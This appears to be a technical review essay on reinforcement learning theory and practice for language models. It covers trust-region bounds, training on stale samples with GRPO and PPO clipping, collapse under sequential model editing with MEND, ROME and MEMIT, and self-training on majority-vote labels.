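L is the approximate gain, calculated over the states the old policy visits. ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action, not an estimation error. α is the change in the policy, measured as the largest share of probability that has moved between actions in any one state. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is large when future rewards count heavily, because an early change can then affect many later rewards.

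The penalty grows with the square of α because the approximation goes wrong only if the new policy has already departed from the old one, reaching different states, and then acts differently there too. Each becomes more likely in proportion to α. For small changes, L grows in proportion to α, so a small enough step in a good direction increases L by more than the penalty and is certain to help.

The safe step can be very small. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible L is 200εα and the penalty is 39,600εα², so the bound can't guarantee improvement once α exceeds about 0.005, or half a percent of the probability in a state. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the theoretical penalty with an adjustable limit on KL divergence, which permits larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee.

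The bound assumes exact knowledge of the old policy's advantages, so it contains no sampling noise. Its penalty comes entirely from the policy's movement, so unlimited data from the old policy would not remove it, as in the noise-free case of the worked example.

After a small step, developers can compute advantages for the new policy and take another step. In theory, they can repeat this safely for many rounds if the advantages are accurate. Accurate advantages require fresh data in practice, and offline developers have only the first dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that their one-step objective has the same form as a version of the bound from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which uses the average change across states instead of the largest. They know of no similar guarantee for methods that go on to evaluate new policies from old data.

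### Long answers from language models

A language model's answer can be thousands of tokens long, and every token changes the state in which the model chooses the next. Developers usually give one reward for the whole answer and don't discount it, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) would be infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version in which the length of the answer, T, plays a similar role:

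true gain ≥ L − 2RT(T − 1)α²

Here R is the largest possible reward and α is the largest share of probability that has moved at any token. Doubling the answer length roughly quadruples the penalty.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the classical bound on the error in the predicted gain for an answer of 4,096 tokens, when the KL divergence between the old and new models is at most 0.0001 at every token. The bound is 1,677, although the largest possible reward is 1, so it gives no useful guarantee even for a change this small.

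The tighter bounds reduce the allowed error to 8.2 if the divergence for the whole answer is 0.01, and to 4.1 under more favourable assumptions about how probability has moved. Both figures are still larger than the maximum reward. The product of the two divergences would have to be about 67 times smaller to bring the 8.2 below 1. The bounds describe the worst case, so a larger update may well improve the model, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

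Li and colleagues also show that a small average change isn't enough for their guarantee, because the change may still be large in a rare state. Their method therefore discards a whole answer from the update if the models differ too much at any of its tokens.

Qi and colleagues criticise PPO's limit on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100, far beyond a typical limit, but moves only about 1% of the total probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19%, yet the ratio of 0.81 can stay within the limit. In their experiments, limiting how much probability moved made training more stable and efficient.

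Some developers have applied the one-step idea to language models. *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) presents a method that estimates the advantages of a fixed reference policy and trains on an offline dataset instead of generating new answers at each iteration. In theory, this can improve on the reference policy unless that policy is already optimal. Many other developers generate new answers regularly but make several updates on each batch.

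## Reusing old outputs in reinforcement learning for language models

Generating answers can take up much of the time in reinforcement learning for language models. A coding agent, for example, may need more than 100 minutes to attempt a small batch of software problems. Developers therefore try to use each batch for many updates, but each update makes the batch more out of date. In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained language models on answers generated 256 updates earlier. When they put no limit on the updates, accuracy sometimes matched that of training on fresh answers for a while, then collapsed.

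### From one batch to several updates

Most experiments in this area use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value network. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program marks each one right or wrong. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

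The developers then split the batch of answers into slices and make one update on each, commonly four updates per batch. Every slice after the first is slightly out of date when it is used, because the earlier updates have changed the model. Each answer is used in only one update, so no data are repeated. Some developers also go over the same answers several times, so their data are both repeated and out of date.

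### The importance ratio and its limits

Training algorithms correct for staleness with the importance ratio, ρ, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Suppose a token's probability was 0.10 when the batch was generated and is now 0.05. The old answers contain this token twice as often as new answers would. Its ratio is 0.5, so each appearance counts half as much, which corrects for the difference.

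This correction is right on average however far the model moves, but large moves make it very noisy. Suppose another token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.90. In 100 choices, the current model would pick it about 90 times and the old model about once, so the correction counts each of the old model's picks 90 times. But there is a 37% chance that the old model never picked the token, which gives a total of 0, and a 26% chance that it picked the token at least twice, which gives 180 or more.

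PPO and GRPO deal with extreme ratios by clipping them. For a token with advantage A, they maximise:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. A token from a good answer stops contributing to training once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token from a bad answer stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. If the token's old probability was 0.10, these limits correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.08. Clipping doesn't fix the probability at these values, since updates on other tokens can still move it.

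Checking each token's ratio separately also misses changes that build up over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 0.99, none comes near the limits, but the current model is about 23,000 times less likely than the old one to write the whole answer. An exact correction would multiply all the ratios together. That product is usually far too noisy, so most algorithms use each token's own ratio and accept some bias. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the resulting error in the update. The bound grows in proportion to eᴰ − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute logarithms of the ratios, about 10 in this example. Like the earlier bounds for long answers, it describes the worst case.

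### Gains on old answers, then collapse

Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of staleness by storing each batch for a set number of updates and then using it only once. They trained six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks. With standard clipping, training on answers 256 updates old lowered average accuracy by 2.6 to 10.6 percentage points compared with training on nearly fresh answers. A 4-billion-parameter model had the largest drop, from 50.7% to 40.1%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later decline.

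The old answers still contained useful information, and clipping was discarding some of it. Clipping removed 1.22% of tokens when the 32-billion-parameter model trained on old answers, and 0.05% when it trained on nearly fresh ones. The removed tokens were disproportionately those where the model was unsure what to write next, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often begin a step in the reasoning. Without clipping, the model initially learned much faster from the old answers, but it later collapsed.

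*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that many updates on fixed data brought rapid gains, but the model's entropy then collapsed. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different tokens, so a model with very low entropy writes nearly the same thing every time.

The harm is much smaller at more ordinary levels of staleness. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,600 updates with three algorithms, making 4, 8 or 16 updates on each batch. Of these algorithms, DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28, and GSPO uses one averaged ratio for each whole answer. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

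| Algorithm | 4 updates per batch | 8 updates per batch | 16 updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.05% | 49.14% | 48.58% |
| DAPO | 51.24% | 51.54% | 48.81% |
| GSPO | 52.44% | 50.12% | 49.03% |

Every algorithm did worse with 16 updates than with 4, but two did slightly better with 8, and GRPO lost only half a point overall. The researchers made the batches larger as they increased the number of updates. Each update always used answers to 256 questions, so a shortage of answers can't explain the decline.

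### When collapse happens

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, looked for a rule to predict collapse. One copy of the model generated answers while a second was trained on them. The first copy received the second's weights only once every S updates. They varied S and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Both models gave the same results. The table shows the number of updates before the reward suddenly dropped.

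| Learning rate (units of 10⁻⁷) | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | No collapse | 160 | 160 |
| 1 | No collapse | No collapse | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on S multiplied by the learning rate. In the units of the table, runs with a product of 16 or less were stable and those with 32 or more collapsed. Further runs narrowed the threshold for the 3-billion-parameter model to between 25.6 and 32. The product is a rough measure of how far the learner can move before the writing copy catches up. Giladi and colleagues' limit for delayed gradients is similar, in that the largest stable step is also roughly inversely proportional to the delay.

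Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate: the number of updates before collapse, multiplied by the learning rate, was always 320. Halving the learning rate therefore either prevents collapse or doubles the number of updates before it, and a developer who stops watching too early can't tell which. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the product was 640 at the one value of S that the researchers tested.

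Song and colleagues explain the two rules with a feedback model. Stale answers can reinforce the direction in which the model has just moved. If the reinforcement is strong enough, the movement persists from one refresh to the next. The AdamW optimiser makes steps roughly the same size, so the model drifts at a speed proportional to the learning rate and collapses after covering a certain distance. This account depends on assumptions about the direction of the drift that the researchers did not establish for real models.

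The agreement in the table is also less exact than it looks. The researchers dated each collapse to a refresh, so with S = 32 the timing is accurate only to within 32 updates. They ran most settings only once, although three runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 gave the same collapse times. The thresholds don't carry over to other experiments. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) took 1,024 updates from each batch with standard clipping, and accuracy levelled off early but did not collapse.

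### Where the damage starts

Tian and colleagues then loosened the clipping limits from 0.8 and 1.2 to 0 and 5. With these limits, a 7-billion-parameter model learned quickly at first but collapsed partway through training. Shortly before the collapse, the average ratio for tokens in below-average answers fell sharply because the model was giving almost no probability to tokens it had once been likely to write. In stable runs, this average stayed near 1.

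To find out which updates caused the collapse, the researchers looked for "trigger" tokens, which have a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.0001. Training still collapsed when they removed only these tokens, but not when they removed the other tokens that came after the first trigger in the same answer. The trigger tokens did little direct harm because their tiny ratios made their updates tiny.

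The later tokens are a problem because each token's ratio leaves out the probability of the tokens before it. Suppose one token's ratio is 0.0001 and the next token's is 1. The current model would reach that next token about 10,000 times less often than the old model did, yet training gives it full weight. The model keeps learning what to avoid in texts it would hardly ever write, and these updates change the same parameters it uses for everything else.

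Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, found a related imbalance between good and bad answers. Most of the tokens in their training data had negative advantages, because models tend to write more on hard questions, which they often get wrong, and get many questions wrong early in training. Raising the upper clipping limit, which lets in more low-probability tokens from good answers, improved performance and counteracted the fall in entropy. Reducing the lower limit, which lets in more low-probability tokens from bad answers, worsened performance and made entropy fall faster.

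### Why pushing probabilities down can run away

The difference between good and bad answers comes partly from how a language model calculates probabilities. The network gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When an update changes the logarithm of a token's probability p, it changes that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p.

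This effect shrinks as training pushes the probability up, from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. It grows as training pushes the probability down, reaching 0.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. The probability can't fall below zero, but the score has no lower limit, and updates continue at nearly full strength long after the token has become too rare to matter.

A correct importance ratio slows this down. If the token had probability 0.5 when the old model wrote it and now has probability 0.01, its ratio is 0.02, so the update is about 2% of full strength. Xi and colleagues suggest that gradients may explode when many tokens in bad answers approach zero probability, but the ratio should largely prevent this for those tokens. The runaway can happen only where the ratio doesn't shrink the updates, such as on the tokens after a trigger, which each have a ratio near 1 even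 though the model no longer writes the passage.

Lowering a token's probability also gives no information about which token should replace it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and training lowers the last token's score until its probability is almost zero. The other two probabilities rise to about 0.78 and 0.22, so most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most likely. Repeating this reduces entropy, even if the most likely token is no better than the alternatives.

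In the terms of the worked example, a bad answer gives the update a direction but no target. Clipping adds an artificial stopping point at a ratio of 0.8. The looser limits used by Tian and colleagues kept a stopping point for good answers, at a ratio of 5, but removed it for bad ones, since a ratio can't fall below 0. The lack of a target may also explain why Sheng and colleagues could safely train the model to imitate all their saved answers, including the wrong ones, even though repeating the original reinforcement-learning updates on those answers ruined it.

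### Signals with a stopping point

If the missing stopping point is to blame, a method with a fixed target should survive more updates on old data. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, built such a method for diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill in the words in any order. Their target gives each answer a probability proportional to:

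(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/α)

Here α controls how far the target departs from the starting model. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and α is 0.5. The target then multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 7.4. If the starting model is right 20% of the time, the target is right 65% of the time, and a model that reaches the target gains nothing more from further updates.

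The method trains the model to imitate its stored answers, weighted to stand in for samples from the target distribution. The weights depend on the reward, the starting model and the model that wrote the answers. They don't change as the current model trains, so developers can store old answers and train on them again. But the target's reliability still depends on the sample. Zhu and colleagues found that small batches caused problems, which they reduced by subtracting a baseline from the weights. The trained models outperformed those from earlier reinforcement-learning methods on several reasoning benchmarks, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed target, and it involves an unusual kind of language model.

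On-policy distillation offers a more direct comparison. A small "student" model writes answers, and a larger "teacher" model supplies the probability that it would have chosen each token. One common version sets the token's advantage to log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability). If the teacher's probability for a token is 0.4 and the student's was 0.1 when it wrote the answer, the advantage is 1.39. If training recalculates the advantage as the student changes, it falls to zero when the student's probability reaches 0.4 and becomes negative above that. If training keeps the original value, it still pushes the probability up at 0.4, and even at 0.8.

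*AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) compared the original advantages with recalculated ones on answers of different ages, using a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. Each doubling of staleness lowered accuracy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination by about 3.7 percentage points with the original advantages and 0.4 points with recalculated ones. Clipping reduced the drop to 1.4 points with the original advantages but increased it to 1.9 points with the recalculated ones, presumably because it removed useful updates that did not need limiting. The answers and the teacher's probabilities were equally old in both cases, so much of the harm came from holding the advantage fixed.

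This remedy works because the teacher provides a target for every token. A right-or-wrong verdict on a whole answer doesn't include a target probability for each token, so developers who use such verdicts need another way to limit the updates.

### Getting more from old answers

Zheng and colleagues replaced the fixed limits with a limit on the whole batch. Their method, M2PO, squares the logarithm of each token's ratio, averages the squares, and removes the most extreme tokens until the average is no more than 0.04. A token with a ratio of 1.22 contributes 0.04, so if every token in a batch has this ratio, none are removed. A token with a ratio of 5 contributes 2.59, as much as 65 such tokens, and is among the first removed. The limit applies only to tokens that have already moved in the direction training is pushing them.

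With answers 256 updates old, M2PO removed 0.06% of tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.22% for standard clipping. M2PO with these old answers did at least as well as GRPO with nearly fresh ones on five of the six models and was half a point behind on the other. Four earlier alternatives to standard clipping mostly broke down early in training on a 3-billion-parameter model, though none was designed for such old data.

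Tian and colleagues kept their loose limits but left below-average answers out of updates if they contained a trigger token. With 1,024 updates per batch, this raised average accuracy from 41.8% to 48.0% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.2% to 68.6% for another. Standard GRPO with four updates per batch reached 47.3% and 66.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model did not fully recover, scoring 48.2% against 50.3% for standard GRPO, but it trained in 26 hours instead of 58. As in the M2PO experiments, the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its benchmark scores.

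Another approach accounts for the earlier part of the answer when weighting each token, which addresses the mismatch behind the trigger tokens more directly. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that one such method, MinPRO, beat M2PO by 1.4 points on average in a strongly off-policy test with an 8-billion-parameter model. It also did best when the data were nearly fresh.

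A method can improve accuracy on stale data without fixing the problem of staleness. Li and colleagues use a random test to select tokens that could plausibly have come from the current model, and give those tokens a weight of 1. This raised GRPO's accuracy by 3.3 points at 16 updates per batch and by 3.5 points at 4 updates per batch. The gains for DAPO and GSPO were also nearly the same at both levels. The method seems to help training in general, but accuracy still fell as updates per batch increased.

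### Errors in the set-up

In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) warns that small mistakes in the training code can change which method appears better. Pan compared a new method, SAN, which doesn't use the old model's probabilities, with truncated importance sampling, which uses the importance ratio but caps it at 2. SAN performed better in two separate training systems, but a line-by-line check of the code and logs then revealed four problems.

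The most serious error was that the code took the "old" probabilities in the ratio from the current model at the start of each update, instead of from the model that had written the answers. Every ratio was therefore exactly 1, so clipping never happened. When the model that wrote the answers received new weights only every 96 updates, this version of PPO peaked at 73 to 74% accuracy on grade-school math problems, then fell to between 10 and 28% in three runs. Truncated importance sampling, which used the right probabilities, ended at 76 to 79%.

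Another bug gave all three runs of truncated importance sampling the same data order, while the other methods had three different orders. Two variants of SAN used a different formula from the one Pan described. Finally, a queue supplied the same batch for training many times. After Pan fixed the comparison, truncated importance sampling matched SAN in one system and trailed it by 7 to 10 points in the other.

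These errors may help explain why studies of collapse disagree. In one of Pan's settings without a working correction, the writing model received new weights every 64 updates, and the product of this interval and the learning rate was 40 times the level at which Song and colleagues saw collapse. Three runs of 100 updates still ended at 74 to 78%, but a run of 300 updates fell from 82% to 72%. The models, data and penalties differed, but researchers may also report the same algorithm for two experiments when clipping works in only one of them. Pan recommends recording each token's probability ratio, measured against the probability that the writing model actually used.

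The software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same answer, even when the weights are identical. Li and colleagues used DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a 30-billion-parameter "mixture of experts" model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The two programs sometimes chose different parts, and accuracy rose and then collapsed. Correcting for the different choices made training more stable, so a collapse that seems to come from old data may partly come from this mismatch.

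### Batch size and repetition

A fault in Pan's queue accidentally made it possible to separate the effect of repetition from that of staleness. Pan wanted every batch to be 32 updates old, but until the queue filled up, it kept supplying its first batch, so the first 33 updates all used the same 48 answers to six questions. Pan then corrected the queue so that every update used a different batch, while keeping the age of the data at each update the same as before.

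Truncated importance sampling ended with an average reward of almost zero in all four runs with the repeated batch, compared with 0.70 in both runs with different batches. The collapse began after update 50, well after the repetition had stopped, so a developer looking only at the current data would have missed the cause. This is good evidence that reusing a very small sample can do harm that its age doesn't explain. But SAN learned steadily with both the repeated batch and the different batches, so the harm also depends on the training method. The experiment used only one 1.5-billion-parameter model and a fairly high learning rate.

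More samples can also make old data safer to use. Kang and colleagues had the student sample several possible next tokens at each point in an answer, and the teacher gave its probability for each. With one sample, accuracy on the 2025 examination fell by 0.38 points each time staleness doubled, compared with 0.23 points with four samples. The samples were equally old, so the improvement came from averaging out noise. Using more than four samples gave similar accuracy.

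Even when the collection of answers is fixed, the number used in each update can affect accuracy. Tian and colleagues generated eight answers to every training question with the starting model and used them for the entire run. Training on 32 questions per update gave 1,259 updates and an average accuracy of 44.2%, while training on 256 gave only 157 updates and 41.9%. The smaller updates were noisier, and the last ones used much staler answers, but the benefit of the extra updates outweighed these drawbacks.

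They also kept the size and number of updates the same and changed only how often the model wrote new answers. Over 4,096 updates, accuracy was 47.3% when the model wrote answers in eight rounds, 48.0% with four rounds, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one, in which the starting model wrote all the answers. The total number of answers was the same each time, so the 2.3-point difference between four rounds and one reflects the age of the answers. With safeguards against runaway updates, answers from the starting model remained useful for thousands of updates, though occasionally writing new ones worked better.

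## Learned weight edits: one edit and many edits

A model editor is a network that turns a language model's error on one fact into a change to the model's weights. Developers use editors to correct single facts without retraining the whole model. They usually train the editor on the model's original weights, but every edit changes those weights. In one experiment, an editor's success rate fell from 94% on single edits to 0.1% after ten edits in a row.

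### How MEND makes an edit

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced an editor called MEND. Suppose a language model names Theresa May as the UK's prime minister and its developers want it to name Boris Johnson. They first calculate the gradient of the model's error on this question, as in ordinary training. Updating the weights with the raw gradient would fix the answer, but training on a single example tends to overfit. The model may still get a rephrased question wrong, or change its answers to unrelated questions. MEND therefore passes the gradient through a small editor network before changing any weights.

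A full gradient is too large for a small network to process. If a layer has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, its gradient has 100 million entries. But for a single token the gradient has a simple form:

gradient = δuᵀ

Here u lists the layer's inputs, and δ lists how fast the error changes with each of its outputs. Every entry of the gradient is one number from δ times one number from u, so 20,000 numbers describe it completely. The editor takes u and δ and returns altered versions, ũ and δ̃. The edited weights are:

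new W = W − αδ̃ũᵀ

where α is a step size that the editor learns for each layer. If the text has several tokens, MEND adds up their changes. The editor starts out returning its inputs unaltered, so it begins with the ordinary gradient and learns to improve on it.

Its training loss has two parts:

loss = 0.1 × (−log p) + KL divergence

The probability p is what the edited model assigns to the new answer when the question is rephrased, for example as "Who is the UK PM?" The KL divergence measures how much the edit changes the model's answers to an unrelated question. The editor thus learns to make corrections that carry over to other wordings and leave other answers unchanged.

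This training updates only the editor. Each practice edit starts from the language model's original weights, so the training never includes a model that the editor has already edited.

Developers using MEND calculate a new gradient for each fact. Each edit in a long series therefore addresses a new error, whereas the fixed update in the worked example repeated one correction. The signal generator, which turns each gradient into a weight change, stays fixed.

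### Single edits and simultaneous edits

Mitchell and colleagues measured edit success as accuracy on the edited question and its rephrasings. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, MEND succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. MEND also worsened the model's predictions of other text only about a quarter as much as fine-tuning did. On a 2.8-billion-parameter question-answering model, MEND succeeded 88% of the time and fine-tuning succeeded 58% of the time.

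MEND is also fast. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEND made 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME, an editor that computes each change separately, took more than 12 hours.

But simultaneous edits can interfere with each other. By the formula above, an edit changes the layer's output for any input x by −αδ̃(ũ·x). This is zero only if x is at right angles to ũ, so an edit for one fact also slightly changes the output for every other fact whose input overlaps with ũ. These side effects add up as the number of edits grows.

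Mitchell and colleagues tested single and multiple edits on a 139-million-parameter model. They calculated every edit from the original weights and added the edits together. Success was 98% with one edit, 89% with 25 and 67% with 125. They had trained each editor on those same weights to make the number of edits it was tested on at once, so the decline can't be explained by an editor trained on older weights.

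### Ten edits in a row

Sequential editing is much harder for MEND. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time, using sets of 1,000 false statements that the model had to learn as true. With MEND, the model forgot earlier edits almost at once, and its performance on ordinary language tasks dropped suddenly.

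Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, had already tested whether the editor's training was the cause. They used an earlier editor, KnowledgeEditor, which also transforms gradients. They trained one version on single edits and another on runs of ten edits, each starting from the weights the previous one had left. The table shows results on zsRE, a set of factual questions.

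| Method | Success after one edit | Success after ten edits | Change in accuracy on other questions after ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 99.4% | 82.7% | −2.4 points |
| Editor trained on single edits | 94.3% | 0.1% | −21.0 points |
| Editor trained on runs of ten | Not reported | 87.6% | −1.7 points |

The model answered only 21% of the questions correctly before editing, and the editor trained on single edits reduced its accuracy to about zero. Gradient descent uses no learned editor, so its smaller decline roughly shows how much harm ten edits do through interference alone.

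Both editors learned from the same set of about 121,000 questions, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference between them. The second editor could learn how to edit weights that had already changed, but it couldn't learn to make early edits that helped later ones, because training didn't pass the error from a later edit back to the edits before it. The difference is therefore good evidence that the first editor failed because its corrections were wrong for the changed weights.

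The effect was smaller on true-or-false tasks. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, success after ten edits was 74% for the editor trained on single edits, 91% for the one trained on runs of ten, and 93% for an ordinary optimiser.

### Retraining the editor

If the editor has gone out of date, retraining it on the current weights should help. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, tried this with MEND and MALMEN, a later editor that uses least squares to combine many edits. They made 8,000 edits, in 400 batches of 20, to three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also introduced a new editor, RLEdit. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked after all the edits had been made.

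| Editor | FEVER, Llama-3 | FEVER, Gemma-2 | FEVER, Mistral | zsRE, Llama-3 | zsRE, Gemma-2 | zsRE, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND, retrained | 10.4 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 0.0 | 94.6 | 16.7 | 9.9 | 46.6 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN, retrained | 5.7 | 88.3 | 17.7 | 12.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 95.3 | 95.4 | 89.0 | 89.4 | 84.4 | 71.1 |

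Retraining raised average success by only about three percentage points for MEND and two for MALMEN, and it made MALMEN worse on one task. MEND's 50.9% success on FEVER is no better than guessing between true and false, and the edited model kept fewer than 1% of its answers to unrelated questions.

The paper's appendix gives the retraining interval as three batches, or 60 facts, while a caption describes retraining for each new edit, so it is unclear how up to date the editors were. Even a fully up-to-date editor would start from a model that earlier edits had damaged. MEND's loss compares the model before and after a single edit, so retraining would presumably teach the editor to preserve that damage along with the rest of the model's behavior.

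RLEdit was much more successful, although its editor also stays fixed once editing begins. Li and colleagues train the editor on sequences of edits, each made on top of the last. After each edit, they score it for getting the new fact right, leaving unrelated answers as they were in the original model, keeping the last ten edits intact and making only small changes. They then adjust the editor to raise the total score for the sequence. After 20,000 edits to Llama-3, 91% of the edits on zsRE and 94% of those on FEVER still worked.

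After 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3, success was 88.7% with the full method and 0.6% without the sequence training. Removing the score for earlier edits or the penalty on large changes only lowered it to 88.6%. A fixed editor can therefore keep working as the model changes if its training included similar changes. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of handling changed weights from the benefit of learning to make edits that interfere less.

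*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) also attribute the harm from repeated edits to the growing mismatch between a fixed editor and a changing model. Like MEND, UltraEdit takes a layer's hidden state and the gradient as inputs, but it calculates the weight change with a formula instead of a trained network. MEND rescales its inputs by averages calculated once from its training set, while UltraEdit updates these averages with every batch of edits. Gu and colleagues report high accuracy after up to 2 million edits.

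Out-of-date averages could plausibly do serious harm. When Mitchell and colleagues removed the rescaling from MEND, single-edit success fell from 86% to 2% on one small model but hardly changed on another. However, UltraEdit both updates the averages and replaces the trained network, so its success doesn't show which change matters more.

### Editors that learn no signal

ROME and its successor MEMIT also break down under sequential editing, although neither has a trained editor that could go out of date. They treat part of the language model as a lookup table, where a key k represents the subject of a fact and a value v leads to the answer. For each edit, they find a value that produces the new answer and then solve for a weight change that maps k to v with little effect on other keys.

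In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, nearly all of ROME's edits worked at first, but the model gradually lost earlier ones. Between 100 and 1,000 edits, it abruptly lost most of the edited facts and its ability to do other language tasks. With MEMIT, the model lost about a third as many facts as with ROME, and GPT-J collapsed suddenly after about 1,400 edits.

With ROME, a single "disabling edit" caused the collapse. It moved the edited layer about 400 times as far as a normal edit, and it ruined the model even when the researchers applied it first, so an accumulation of earlier edits can't have been the cause. With MEMIT, however, the fact that triggered the collapse did no such harm when edited first.

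Growth in the weights is another danger, because the rest of the network has learned to work with outputs of the original size. The usual measure is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that every edit increased the norm of the edited matrices in Llama-3. MEMIT eventually raised it to more than ten times its original value, while AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to directions that hardly affect existing knowledge, doubled it. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found growth with ordinary fine-tuning too, so the problem is not limited to learned editors.

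*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a feedback loop behind this growth. As the weights get larger, the values that the editor calculates from the current model also get larger, and writing them into the model enlarges the weights again. The weight norm grows roughly exponentially. At 0.023% per edit, it would increase tenfold over 10,000 edits. The proposed remedy is to rescale each new value to a controlled size before writing it into the model.

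### Calculating all edits from the original model

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential editing with batch editing, which finds one weight change for all the facts together. On Llama-3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed within 2,000 edits when making edits one at a time, but batch editing still worked after 10,000.

They then derived a sequential rule that gives exactly the same weights as a batch. Leaving out a constant, it is:

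new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

The matrix A combines the keys of the original knowledge with those of every edit so far. The term v − Wk is the gap between the required output, v, and the current output, Wk. The keys and values come from a saved copy of the original model, so each fact has a fixed target that can't grow along with the edited weights.

Liu and colleagues also proved limits on how much the norm can grow over t edits. If the editor ignores earlier edits, each one can add up to the same amount, so the limit is proportional to t. If it takes earlier keys into account, A grows with t and the limit on each new edit shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The total is then at most c(1 + log t), where c is a constant. After 10,000 edits, this limit is 10.2c. For the batch-equivalent rule, the limit is c however many edits there are. The proofs assume that corrections have a maximum size. The feedback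 loop can violate this assumption, so real growth can be much faster when a model is close to collapse.

In a test on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 single edits, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT had a success rate of 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000, while accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%. The norm of one edited layer still rose by 25% over that period, and the norms of the others rose less. Side effects were considerable throughout, with the model keeping its original output on unrelated prompts only 11.3% of the time after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

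The equivalence between sequential and batch editing is exact only when the editor changes a single layer or treats each layer independently. In many methods, changing an early layer alters the keys that reach later layers, so sequential edits can give a different result from a batch edit.

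## Models trained on their own labels

In self-training, a model labels data, trains on its own labels and repeats the process. Developers use it when they have plenty of questions but few verified answers. The labels are a learned error signal, and they contain the model's own mistakes. In one experiment, a language model that relabeled the data at every step roughly doubled its accuracy on competition mathematics and then collapsed. When the researchers stored the starting model's labels and trained on those instead, the model improved about as much and remained stable.

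### Stored labels and renewed labels

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own labels. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer became the label (majority voting). Each solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't.

Voting helps when the model is right more often than not. If a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 31 solutions is right about 87% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is wrong about 87% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such votes pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

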